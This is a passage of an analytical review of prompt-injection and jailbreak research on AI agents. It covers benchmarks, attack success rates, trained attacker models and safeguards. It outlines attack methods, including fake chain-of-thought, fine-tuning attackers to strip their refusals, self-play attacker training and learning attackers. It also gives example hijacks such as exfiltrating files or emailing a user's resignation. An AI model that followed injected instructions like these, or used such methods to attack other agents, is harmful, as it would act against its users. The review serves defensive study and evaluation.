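A developer can often turn reasoning on or off without changing the model, which allows a cleaner comparison than one between two releases. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using the b3 benchmark, which covers 34 models. Each test gives the model everything it would see at one moment in an agent's work, with an attack inserted. The benchmark has ten applications, each with three levels of defence. The researchers chose 210 of the strongest attacks from 194,331 different ones written by players of an online game. They ran each chosen attack five times at every level of its application and averaged the scores.

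Reasoning made most models less vulnerable. The exceptions were two very small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-Nano, which became more vulnerable. Bazinska and colleagues note that the overall result contradicts what Zou and colleagues concluded from the first Gray Swan competition.

Without reasoning, larger models were not meaningfully more secure than smaller ones from the same family, and were occasionally less so. With reasoning, larger models were modestly more secure, with most of the gain between the smallest models and the next size up. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model in its family, had the best score of all.

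Unlike model size, scores on an index of how well models perform as agents clearly correlated with security. Even so, the two most capable models, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security. The correlation probably overstates the benefit of capability, because more capable models are usually newer and have had more safety training. The researchers also selected attacks by how well they worked on seven mostly older models, which put those seven at a disadvantage.

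The benefit of reasoning looks less dependable in later results from Anthropic. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for run-time reasoning, on and off. For the older Opus 4.8, thinking reduced the attack success rate in coding from 17.4% to 7.0% but raised it in web browsing from 17.8% to 31.5%. For Opus 5, it made little difference in either setting. The effect of reasoning seems to depend on the model and the kind of work. b3's single-step tests may also miss problems that develop over a longer task.

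Attackers can also imitate a model's reasoning. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. It succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been trained on attacks from an automated attacker called GPT-Red.

### Developers' results for 2026 models

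Anthropic's system card includes results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark that builds on the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. The benchmark has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the organisers selected because they worked on many models. Its main measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. This was 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 5.9% against Sonnet 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5, all Anthropic models. It was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested other developers' models through their public services, which may have included such safeguards.

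Opus 5 is substantially more capable than Opus 4.8, so its lower rate is consistent with a benefit from capability. But a new generation doesn't always bring such a gain. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to strengthen GPT-5.6, yet the rate only fell from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next generation improved much more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own indirect injection tests, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, the chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. OpenAI says it continued to scale up its training with GPT-Red, but Astra is also far more capable, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training from that of capability. The version of Astra that Gray Swan tested also had safeguards enabled. Astra's 8.5%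 is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because Sol scored seven percentage points worse on the larger set than on the smaller one.

Anthropic's browser tests allow a comparison between models of similar capability. They use 129 environments that Anthropic kept out of training, with ten attempts in each. The results below are for models with extended thinking turned on and no additional safeguards.

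| Model | Successful attempts | Environments with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 |

Anthropic describes Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as comparable on many capability tests, yet attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5. Sonnet 5, from the company's mid-range line, had the lowest attack success rate of the four models. Differences in training seem more likely than differences in capability to explain these results. The ranking is different on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5.

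### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Nagaraj and Lee's formula for the risk over a session's steps also applies to repeated attacks. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For GPT-5.6 Sol, p was 3.1% on Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan benchmark, so 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, but the observed rate was 20.0%.

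Other models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, which are from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6, which are for the model operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
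| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

Attempts are not independent because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. For example, Sol's two figures would both follow if each attempt succeeded about 14% of the time in about 22% of scenarios and never succeeded in the rest. An attacker could then never succeed in more than about 22% of scenarios, however many attempts they made. Real scenarios won't divide so neatly, but the example shows why a single average can't predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

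The browser results show this clustering. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in about 48 of 1,290 attempts (3.70%), all of them in 11 environments. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded about 12 times, across 9 environments. Measured by successful attempts, Sonnet 5 was four times as robust, but attackers could succeed in almost as many environments.

The formula can also underestimate the risk because it doesn't account for attackers learning from failure. An attacker who adjusts each attempt based on the last may become more successful over time.

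### Why two tests rank GPT-5.6 differently

GPT-5.6's three variants, from most to least capable, are Sol, Terra and Luna. The Gray Swan benchmark and OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, which TechRepublic reports, rank them in opposite orders.

| Variant | Gray Swan, success within 15 attempts | OpenAI's tests, average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
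| Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Sol's single-attempt results on the two tests are similar, at 3.1% and 3.77%, so most of the gap between its two figures in the table comes from the number of attempts. The number of attempts can even change which of two models ranks as safer. Suppose one model fails on 40% of attempts in a tenth of scenarios and never in the rest, while another fails on 3% of attempts in every scenario. The first has the higher average failure rate, at 4%, but an attacker given 15 attempts succeeds against it in only 10% of scenarios, compared with 37% for the second.

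The two tests also use different attacks. OpenAI generated its test attacks with GPT-Red, whose attacks it had also used in training, while Gray Swan's came from human participants. All three variants may have learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce, so they differed little on OpenAI's test, while the more capable variants may have coped better with attacks that were not in their training. Similarly, when Howe and colleagues moved the attack string, the larger classifiers kept more of their robustness. This explanation is plausible but untested. The variants may have received different amounts of safety training, and the two tests also use different tasks and possibly different safeguards.

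The gaps in OpenAI's tests are also small. Sol's rate is less than one percentage point above Luna's in those tests, whereas Luna's is more than twice Sol's on the Gray Swan benchmark. The Gray Swan result is better evidence on capability because it compares variants of one generation on attacks that OpenAI's attacker did not write. It suggests that capability helps, but Sol is still far more vulnerable than Opus 5.

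In the GPT-6 generation, more capable models seem to resist attacks better on OpenAI's tests. Astra's resistance of 99.79% implies an attack success rate of 0.21%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives figures that imply rates of about 2.9% for GPT-6 Sol and 4.2% for GPT-6 Luna. These figures are less certain than Astra's because Cross took them from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card.

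A developer choosing between models needs to know which kind of attacker a ranking represents. The average success rate per attempt suits attackers who send one message to each of many systems, while the chance of success within 15 attempts is more informative about an attacker who keeps trying the same system.

### The same models with safeguards

Anthropic repeated its browser tests with auto mode, which adds two safeguards around the model. One inspects tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and the other blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 environments, with or without extended thinking. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no failures, and one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8.

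Attackers succeeded in none of the 129 environments, but even if these were a random sample of what agents meet in practice, the true share of vulnerable environments could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The results are also specific to browsing. In coding tests with 200 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 4 of 40 scenarios with the safeguard that inspects tool results, the only one Anthropic used, and in 13 without it.

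In the browser tests, adding auto mode helped more than upgrading the model. Opus 4.8 with auto mode allowed one successful attack, while the more capable Opus 5 without it allowed about 48. Anthropic had reported a similar result for earlier models in its browser extension. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 reduced the attack success rate from 13.8% to 8.0%, but keeping Sonnet 4 and adding improved safeguards reduced it to 2.0%.

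## Attackers also gain from more capable models

Most comparisons between an older and a newer model use the same attacks on both, so they show how an upgrade changes the risk from one kind of attacker. But attackers can also use more capable models to write injections, study how an agent responds and revise the text. The probability that the agent is hijacked then depends on both the model that drives it and the model the attacker uses.

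### How attack success depends on both models

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied both the attacker and the target. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They tested more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 attacker models and 29 targets. In each pair, the attacker tried to jailbreak the target, which means getting it to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. The researchers tried up to four attack methods on each pair and kept the highest success rate. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and in most methods it saw the target's replies and revised its approach.

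Models with safety training usually refuse to attack other models. Panfilov and colleagues removed this obstacle by fine-tuning the attackers, all open-weight models, on about 1,500 harmful examples and some ordinary ones. The attackers' scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of knowledge and reasoning that INFUSE also used, changed by at most four percentage points.

An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. More capable targets were harder to break. The best success rate against a target fell gradually as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached that of the strongest attacker, about 0.62, and fell quickly above it.

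To predict the success rate for a given pair, the researchers defined a capability gap:

**gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))**

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 counts for nearly as much as a rise from 0.60 to 0.80. For each target, they fitted a straight line between the gap and the logit of the ASR. The median line was:

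**logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79**

The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into percentages. It predicts a success rate of 72% at a gap of +1, 31% when the two models are equally capable and 7% at a gap of −1. The rate falls quickly but smoothly, and a target that is only as capable as its attacker is still far from secure.

A version of the curve fitted to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also closely matched the results for Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models, which all outscored every attacker. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the median line. Panfilov and colleagues attribute their robustness to heavy safety training, though the Llama 2 models in this group were also known for refusing some harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. The curve therefore describes models with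 fairly typical safety training, and a developer's models can be more or less robust than it predicts.

Attackers' success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with the science and engineering parts. The researchers suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion. The evidence for this is weak, because models that do well on one part of the benchmark tend to do well on all of them, and multiple-choice questions about psychology don't measure persuasiveness. The correlation still gives developers a reason to test a new model's ability to persuade and manipulate as well as its technical skills.

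### When the attacker upgrades too

Suppose a target and an attacker both use a model that scores 0.60, and a new model scores 0.80. The median curve gives these predictions.

| | Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the old model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 31% |
| Only the target upgrades | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.98 | 8% |
| Both upgrade | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 31% |
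| Only the attacker upgrades | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.98 | 71% |

If only the target upgrades, the predicted attack success rate falls from 31% to 8%. If the attacker also gets the new model, the rate returns to 31%. The upgrade is still worthwhile, because without it the predicted rate against the new attacker would be 71%. But a deployer who compares this year's risk with last year's may see no improvement.

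The situation in the last row can arise even if the target doesn't change. A company may keep the same model in a product for months while developers release stronger open-weight models, whose safety training attackers can cheaply remove. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retest deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears.

They also used the curve to forecast how well people will do as attackers, assuming that a human red-teamer would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. This gives a success rate of about 64% against a target that scores 0.80 and 11% against one that scores 0.95. This is the least convincing use of the curve, because a benchmark score is a doubtful measure of a person's skill at attacking models. People also share tricks, learn from one target to the next and can use language models themselves.

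### Whether the pattern holds for agents

Panfilov and colleagues did not test agents, and the curve could look different for indirect prompt injection than for jailbreaking. A jailbreaker writes as the user, whose requests the model is supposed to take seriously. Text in a stranger's email should have no authority, so making it resemble a trusted source may matter more than making it persuasive. An attack on an agent may also have to produce a series of actions rather than just the harmful answer that a jailbreak needs.

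More direct evidence comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which tested several defending models against attackers of different strengths. The defenders resisted fewer attacks from stronger attackers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. When it attacked itself, it resisted 87% of attacks if the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest query budget. That 34% attack success rate is close to the 31% that the chat curve predicts for equal models, but this may well be a coincidence because the tasks and budgets are so different. Stronger attackers seem to have an advantage against agents too, but the exact curve has not been tested on them.

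An attacker also needs a suitable target to practise on. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that attacks developed with access to an open model's internals did not transfer to frontier models. One automated method succeeded 45.2% of the time against agents based on a Qwen model, but an attacker who practised only on Qwen could not expect similar results against a closed model. This limits attackers who can't query their target or a similar system.

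### Training a model to attack agents

Panfilov and colleagues gave their attacker models instructions and examples, but did not train them specifically to break other models. They warn that such training could make a model a much better attacker than its benchmark score suggests, and OpenAI's work shows how large this effect can be.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before committing to a final version. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the behaviour that led to successful attacks. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office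 reply, but an email planted by the attacker caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI builds these attackers from its frontier models, and says that as base models get stronger, the attacker "naturally becomes more capable as well". This helps OpenAI keep testing its own defences against stronger attacks, but anyone else who can train a strong model to attack can get the same improvement.

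Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a larger version of this approach. They trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5 and using about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. In each round, GPT-Red received a goal and one place to put its text, such as a search result or an email. It could test drafts on a defending model before submitting one. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack succeeded within the rules, while the defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Through this self-play, both models learned from each round and faced steadily harder opponents.

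In a smaller self-play experiment, later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender. Training against a single defender often led the attacker to rely on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers used many defenders with different weaknesses.

Wallace and colleagues then compared attackers against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it had one attempt and could not test drafts. It did better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. OpenAI ran this comparison itself on its own copy of the competition, and Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red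 would not.

GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 began with the same weights, so the difference between them comes mainly from GPT-Red's training to attack. On ten data-theft tasks in another test, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier ones but stalled on the harder ones. A general benchmark would not have shown this difference. The capability gap may therefore understate the strength of an attacker who has trained a model to attack.

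### Using the attacks for defence

OpenAI also uses the attacks it finds for adversarial training. After finding a new class of attacks on Atlas, it trained a new version of the browser agent to ignore them and released that version to all users. It used records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

GPT-Red played the same part in training GPT-5.6. To check whether the model had learned more than a list of known attacks, Wallace and colleagues kept some attacks, whole datasets and all agentic coding out of its training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these held-out tests, so its resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but not completely.

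GPT-5.6 also resists GPT-Red itself much better than earlier models did. These tests favour the defender, because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red is based on the previous generation and was never trained against GPT-5.6. They resemble the row of the worked example where only the target is upgraded. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and adjust its attacks in some of the tests, but an attacker built from GPT-5.6 and trained against it would be a harder test.

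Developers have advantages over outside attackers. OpenAI's own attackers can see reasoning that the company hides from the public. OpenAI can also afford very large training runs, and it keeps GPT-Red internal. But a developer has to defend against attacks that nobody has found yet, and an outside attacker can keep working on a released model until the next update.

### Attackers that learn from failure

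An attacker can improve without any training. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an existing model, Grok-4.3, to attack agents that operated a computer. In each of 50 cases, the agent read a forum page as part of an ordinary task, and the attacker controlled one comment on the page. Grok-4.3 had up to ten attempts per case. After each failed attempt, it analysed what had gone wrong and wrote down a general lesson, which it could use in later attempts on any case. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, which a program checked from the final state of the computer.

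| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hand-written injection | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Tailored to each case, without lessons | 34% | 10% | 8% |
| Tailored to each case, with lessons | 54% | 24% | 28% |

Opus 4.8 was safer than Opus 4.6 against all three of these attacks. However, the learning attacker succeeded in 12 of 50 cases against Opus 4.8, while the fixed injection had succeeded in 8 of 50 against Opus 4.6. An attacker who switched from the fixed injection to the learning method between the two releases would therefore have succeeded at least as often after the upgrade. The learning attacker also succeeded in more than a quarter of cases against Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had looked completely secure against the fixed injection.

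The lessons also helped against other models. Xiong and colleagues took two lessons learned from attacking Opus 4.6 and tried each on the other models without further learning. Success rose from 10% to 14% or 16% against Opus 4.8, and from 8% to 12% or 18% against Gemini. With 50 cases, these gains are two to five extra successes, so their exact size is unreliable. Gains were larger when the researchers applied the full set of lessons to 50 new cases involving a different kind of task. With one attempt per case, success rose from 28% to 48% against Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% against Opus 4.8, and from 6% to 26% against Gemini. General strategies seem to transfer better than text tuned to one model's internals, so attackers can keep some of what they learn when a target moves to a new model.

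Adaptation helped less in a broader test. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, used five types of attack against eight web agents on nine simulated websites. Their adaptive attacker succeeded 20.4% of the time, compared with 15.2% for one that made as many attempts but didn't learn from the results. These rates count every attempt, including early ones made while the attacker was still gathering experience, whereas Xiong and colleagues counted a case as broken if any of ten attempts succeeded. Huang and colleagues also limited the attacker to a predefined set of options. Their attacks disrupted users' tasks more than Xiong and colleagues' did. The agents in *ANGLER* completed 44.4% of tasks under attack and 61.9% without it, while those in Xiong and colleagues' tests still completed 94% to 98% under attack.

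## What a more capable agent does once it is hijacked

A hijacked agent has to carry out the attacker's task, which takes largely the same skills as its user's work. A more capable model could be harder to hijack and still do more damage, because it completes more of the attacker's tasks once hijacked or because its user has given it wider permissions.

### Why weak agents can look safe

Many studies report an ASR that counts only finished attacks. In those studies:

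**ASR = probability of hijack × completion rate**

A low ASR can therefore come from resistance or from incompetence. In a hypothetical example, attackers hijack a weak model in 60% of attempts, and it finishes their task in 10% of those cases. They hijack a strong model in 30% of attempts, and it finishes their task in 80% of those cases. The ASRs are 6% and 24%. The weak model is twice as easy to hijack, but a buyer who saw only the ASRs would think it four times as safe. An upgrade lowers the ASR only if the hijack rate falls by a larger factor than the completion rate rises.

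Early results on agents probably reflect this. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models as agents that handled email, banking, travel bookings and workplace chat. The researchers paired users' tasks with attackers' tasks to make 629 test cases, and planted a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. A program checked whether the attacker's goal was achieved. More capable models tended to be easier to attack (inverse scaling). The researchers found this unsurprising, because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked.

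The results for individual attacks fit this explanation. The goal of one attack was to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both. In the workplace chat tests, where the goal was typically to make the agent send a colleague a phishing link, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time. The simplicity of the task is only part of the reason, because the attackers also controlled much of what the agent read in those tests.

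AgentDojo's inverse scaling is now mainly of historical interest. All the models solved fewer than 66% of the ordinary tasks, so incompetence could often protect them from attacks. Even in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. It was the most capable of the ten models, and it combined usefulness with resistance to attack better than GPT-4o, which was almost as capable.

Debenedetti and colleagues inferred the role of incompetence from the ASRs. In *WASP*, Evtimov and colleagues (2025) separately measured how often attacks diverted an agent and how often they reached the attacker's goal, using agents that browsed copies of sites such as GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted the agent in up to 86% of runs but reached the attacker's goal in at most 17%, which they call "security by incompetence". The two figures may come from different agents, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a completion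 rate. But the large gap still shows that many agents started on an attacker's task and could not finish it.

### Attempts and successes by computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents in a virtual machine connected to copies of a forum, a file-sharing service and a chat service. A user asked for help with a task such as installing software, and the page with the instructions also contained text from an attacker. This text claimed that the agent first had to do something else, such as delete a system file, stop a service or send out a private document. In the main tests, each run began on the page with the attacker's text, so an agent could not avoid the attack by failing to reach that page.

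Scripts checked whether each attack had succeeded, which gives the ASR. GPT-4o read the run records and judged whether the agent had tried to carry out the attack, which gives an attempt rate close to the probability of hijack. The last column below is the ASR divided by the attempt rate. It is approximate because an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs, and a language model judged the attempts.

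| Agent | Attempt rate | ASR | Implied completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general harness | 92.5% | 66.2% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general harness | 64.3% | 41.4% | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general harness | 59.0% | 39.3% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% | 67% |
| OpenAI's Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% | 65% |

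An upgrade can make a system less safe even when the new model is harder to hijack. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the attacker's task less often than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it completed a much larger share of the tasks it attempted, so the ASR rose from 31.2% to 42.9%. The attempt rate fell by about 13%, but it would have had to fall by about 37% to offset the higher completion rate. In the general harness, the completion rate hardly changed between the same two models, and the ASR fell slightly.

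The completion rate also depends on what the attacker wants. When the goal was to damage data, which often took a single command, GPT-4o completed at least 95% of the attacks it attempted. To steal a file, the agent had to find it, read it and send it out through another service. No agent managed this on the forum or the file-sharing service, although GPT-4o tried in 88% and 73% of cases respectively. On the chat service, where sending a message is easy, GPT-4o tried every time and succeeded in 30% of cases. An average completion rate therefore depends on the mix of attacks, and a benchmark full of simple attacks will make it look as if attackers can reliably get a hijacked agent to achieve their goals.

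### What changed with newer agents

Liao and colleagues then ran several agents, including newer ones, on whole tasks from the beginning, so each agent had to find its own way to the page with the injection. They used 50 cases in which attacks on the earlier agents had succeeded most often, and inspected the outcomes by hand. Their categories let readers separate reaching the injection, starting on the attacker's task and finishing it.

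| Agent | Reached the injection | Hijacked, of those that reached it | Finished, of those hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, user approves everything | 39 of 50 | 23 of 39 (59%) | 21 of 23 (91%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 (77%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 (89%) | 38 of 39 (97%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |

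Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 both had an ASR of 50%, because Opus 4.6's greater resistance to the injection was offset by its greater competence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always followed the injection when it saw it, but it failed to reach the page in 15 cases and to finish the attack in seven. Opus 4.6 reached the page every time, recognised the injection in half the cases and carried out the attack in the other half. If it had reached the page and finished the attack only as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, its ASR would have been about 27%.

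Opus 4.5 had the highest ASR of the group, at 83%. It was nearly as easy to hijack as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and no longer made the mistakes that had protected the older agent. The researchers picked attacks that had worked on earlier agents, which should, if anything, have favoured Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not in the table because ten of its runs ended abruptly, had an ASR of 60%.

These results also show that greater capability can increase how often an agent is exposed to injections. An agent that gets lost before it reaches the attacker's page never reads the injection. In deployment, a better agent will open more messages, follow more links and read more search results while doing the same job.

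The harm this mechanism can add is limited. Once an agent always reaches the page and finishes the task, further gains in capability can't raise the ASR for that attack. Opus 4.6 had reached this limit in all 50 cases, so a successor could only match its ASR or lower it by recognising more injections. The limit doesn't apply to harder attacks. Cases picked for past success probably include little of the data theft that earlier agents could not manage, and a more capable agent may still do a good deal more harm there.

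### How much extra work an attack requires

Some attacks give the agent a separate task, while others change one detail of the job it is already doing. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) compared both kinds while testing a defence. The figures below are for agents without that defence, one based on the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B and the other on GPT-5.6 Luna.

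| Kind of attack | Test cases | ASR, Qwen3.8-27B | ASR, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from the user's task, which doesn't require reading the injection | 42 | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| Presented as a necessary step in the user's task | 65 | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| Replaces a detail that the user's task needs | 78 | 43.6% | 38.5% |

In the Qwen column, an attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs. Luna had only one run per case, so the table can't show which model is safer. Results differ much more between kinds of attack than between models.

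The test cases in the first row come from WASP, where many attacks had failed because the agents were not capable enough to complete them. That can hardly be the main reason for the low ASRs here. While under attack, Luna completed 97.6% of the users' tasks in these cases and the Qwen model completed 81.7%. Both could comment on posts and navigate a site, which is much of what the attacks required. They more likely ignored instructions unrelated to their tasks. Seip and colleagues did not measure attempts separately, and some attacks required several steps of navigation, so unfinished attacks may still account for part of the result.

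An attack that replaces a detail of the user's task needs almost no extra skill from the agent. In one example, the user wants a sales report sent to a colleague, and an email from a lookalike address asks for it. An agent that falls for this does the same task but sends the report to the wrong person. The user's goal and the attacker's usually exclude each other in these cases. Luna achieved the user's goal in 60.3% of them and the attacker's in 38.5%, which leaves only about 1% in which it achieved neither. Weak agents often fail at both, but Luna rarely does, so the result depends mainly on whether it notices the wrong detail, such as the lookalike address.

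Two frontier models did better on ten attacks that Seip and colleagues considered hard. With Anthropic's default safeguards on, Claude Opus 5 completed all ten users' tasks and fell for none of the attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both emails from a lookalike sender, and sent the report to the impostor. Opus 5's result is strong evidence that high capability and a low hijack rate can go together, but with only ten attempts, its true hijack rate could be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

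### When another agent gives the harmful instruction

In some compound systems, an agent also takes instructions from other agents. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, built five systems of this kind, including a travel planner and a small software company. They instructed one agent to manipulate the others into a harmful action, such as buying something without permission or adding a vulnerability to code. The manipulator could not take the action itself. Their benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has a core dataset of 238 such actions. They used rules to check from the agents' tool calls whether the action had taken place.

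The larger model was usually more vulnerable. The attack success rate was 67.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 81.7% for the 70-billion-parameter one. It was 62.4% for GPT-4o mini and 75.5% for GPT-4.1. Nöther and colleagues also report a clear trend in which models that produce better work are more vulnerable.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the manipulator always ran on the same model as its victims. Switching to the larger Llama makes the victims more competent but also makes the manipulator more persuasive, and Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attackers succeed more often. The researchers' other tests help separate the two effects because they use a fixed text in place of the manipulator. When that text was part of the user's message, the ASR rose from 52.0% for the smaller Llama to 64.1% for the larger. When it arrived in a tool's output,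 as in indirect prompt injection, the average ASR rose only from 27.5% to 30.9%. The ASR in these tool-output tests rose from 20.6% to 46.0% in the personal assistant but fell from 23.1% to 10.0% in the software company.

The Qwen results are another reason for caution. Qwen3, which reasons before it acts, had the lowest ASR of the eight models against the manipulator, at 40.1%, compared with 70.8% for the older Qwen2.5. But in the travel planner, Qwen3 had the highest, at 94.6%. ASR also counts an agent that refused the same as one that tried and failed. BAD-ACTS therefore shows that larger models carry out harmful actions more often, but not whether they are easier to persuade or more competent.

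Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied injected text that agents copy to one another. They argue that a stronger model is more dangerous once compromised because it carries out the malicious instructions more effectively. This agrees with the computer-use results, though they compared models from 2024.

### How much harm follows

A completed attack can be trivial or ruinous, and researchers have measured severity much less often than success. The most direct attempt is by Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, who used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate 375 harmful tasks, each with a planned sequence of tool calls. Human experts then checked the tasks and the labels that marked each step as harmful or harmless. For example, searching for public information about someone is harmless, but using it to write a phishing email is not. For each run, the researchers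 calculated:

**harm progression score = harmful steps carried out ÷ harmful steps in the task**

A score of 1 means that the agent carried out every harmful step, using simulated tools. The harmful request, sometimes disguised as part of a respectable project, came from the user rather than from an injection. The study therefore measures what agents do with a harmful task they have accepted. This is relevant to hijacked agents, but they may not behave in exactly the same way.

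Ma and colleagues found no simple relationship between capability and safety, and concluded that capability magnifies whatever safety profile a model already has. Their main evidence is the study's two most capable models, both versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The Instruct version had an average harm score of 0.242, and the Thinking version, which Alibaba trained to reason at length, had 0.689.

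The study's scores appear to be averages over all harmful tasks, with refused tasks mostly counted as zero, since no model's score exceeds the share of tasks it did not refuse. Dividing a model's score by that share gives a rough estimate of how far it went when it did not refuse.

| Model | Tasks refused | Average harm score | Harm score ÷ share not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.0% | 0.132 | 0.55 |
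| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 0.137 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4% | 0.242 | 0.95 |
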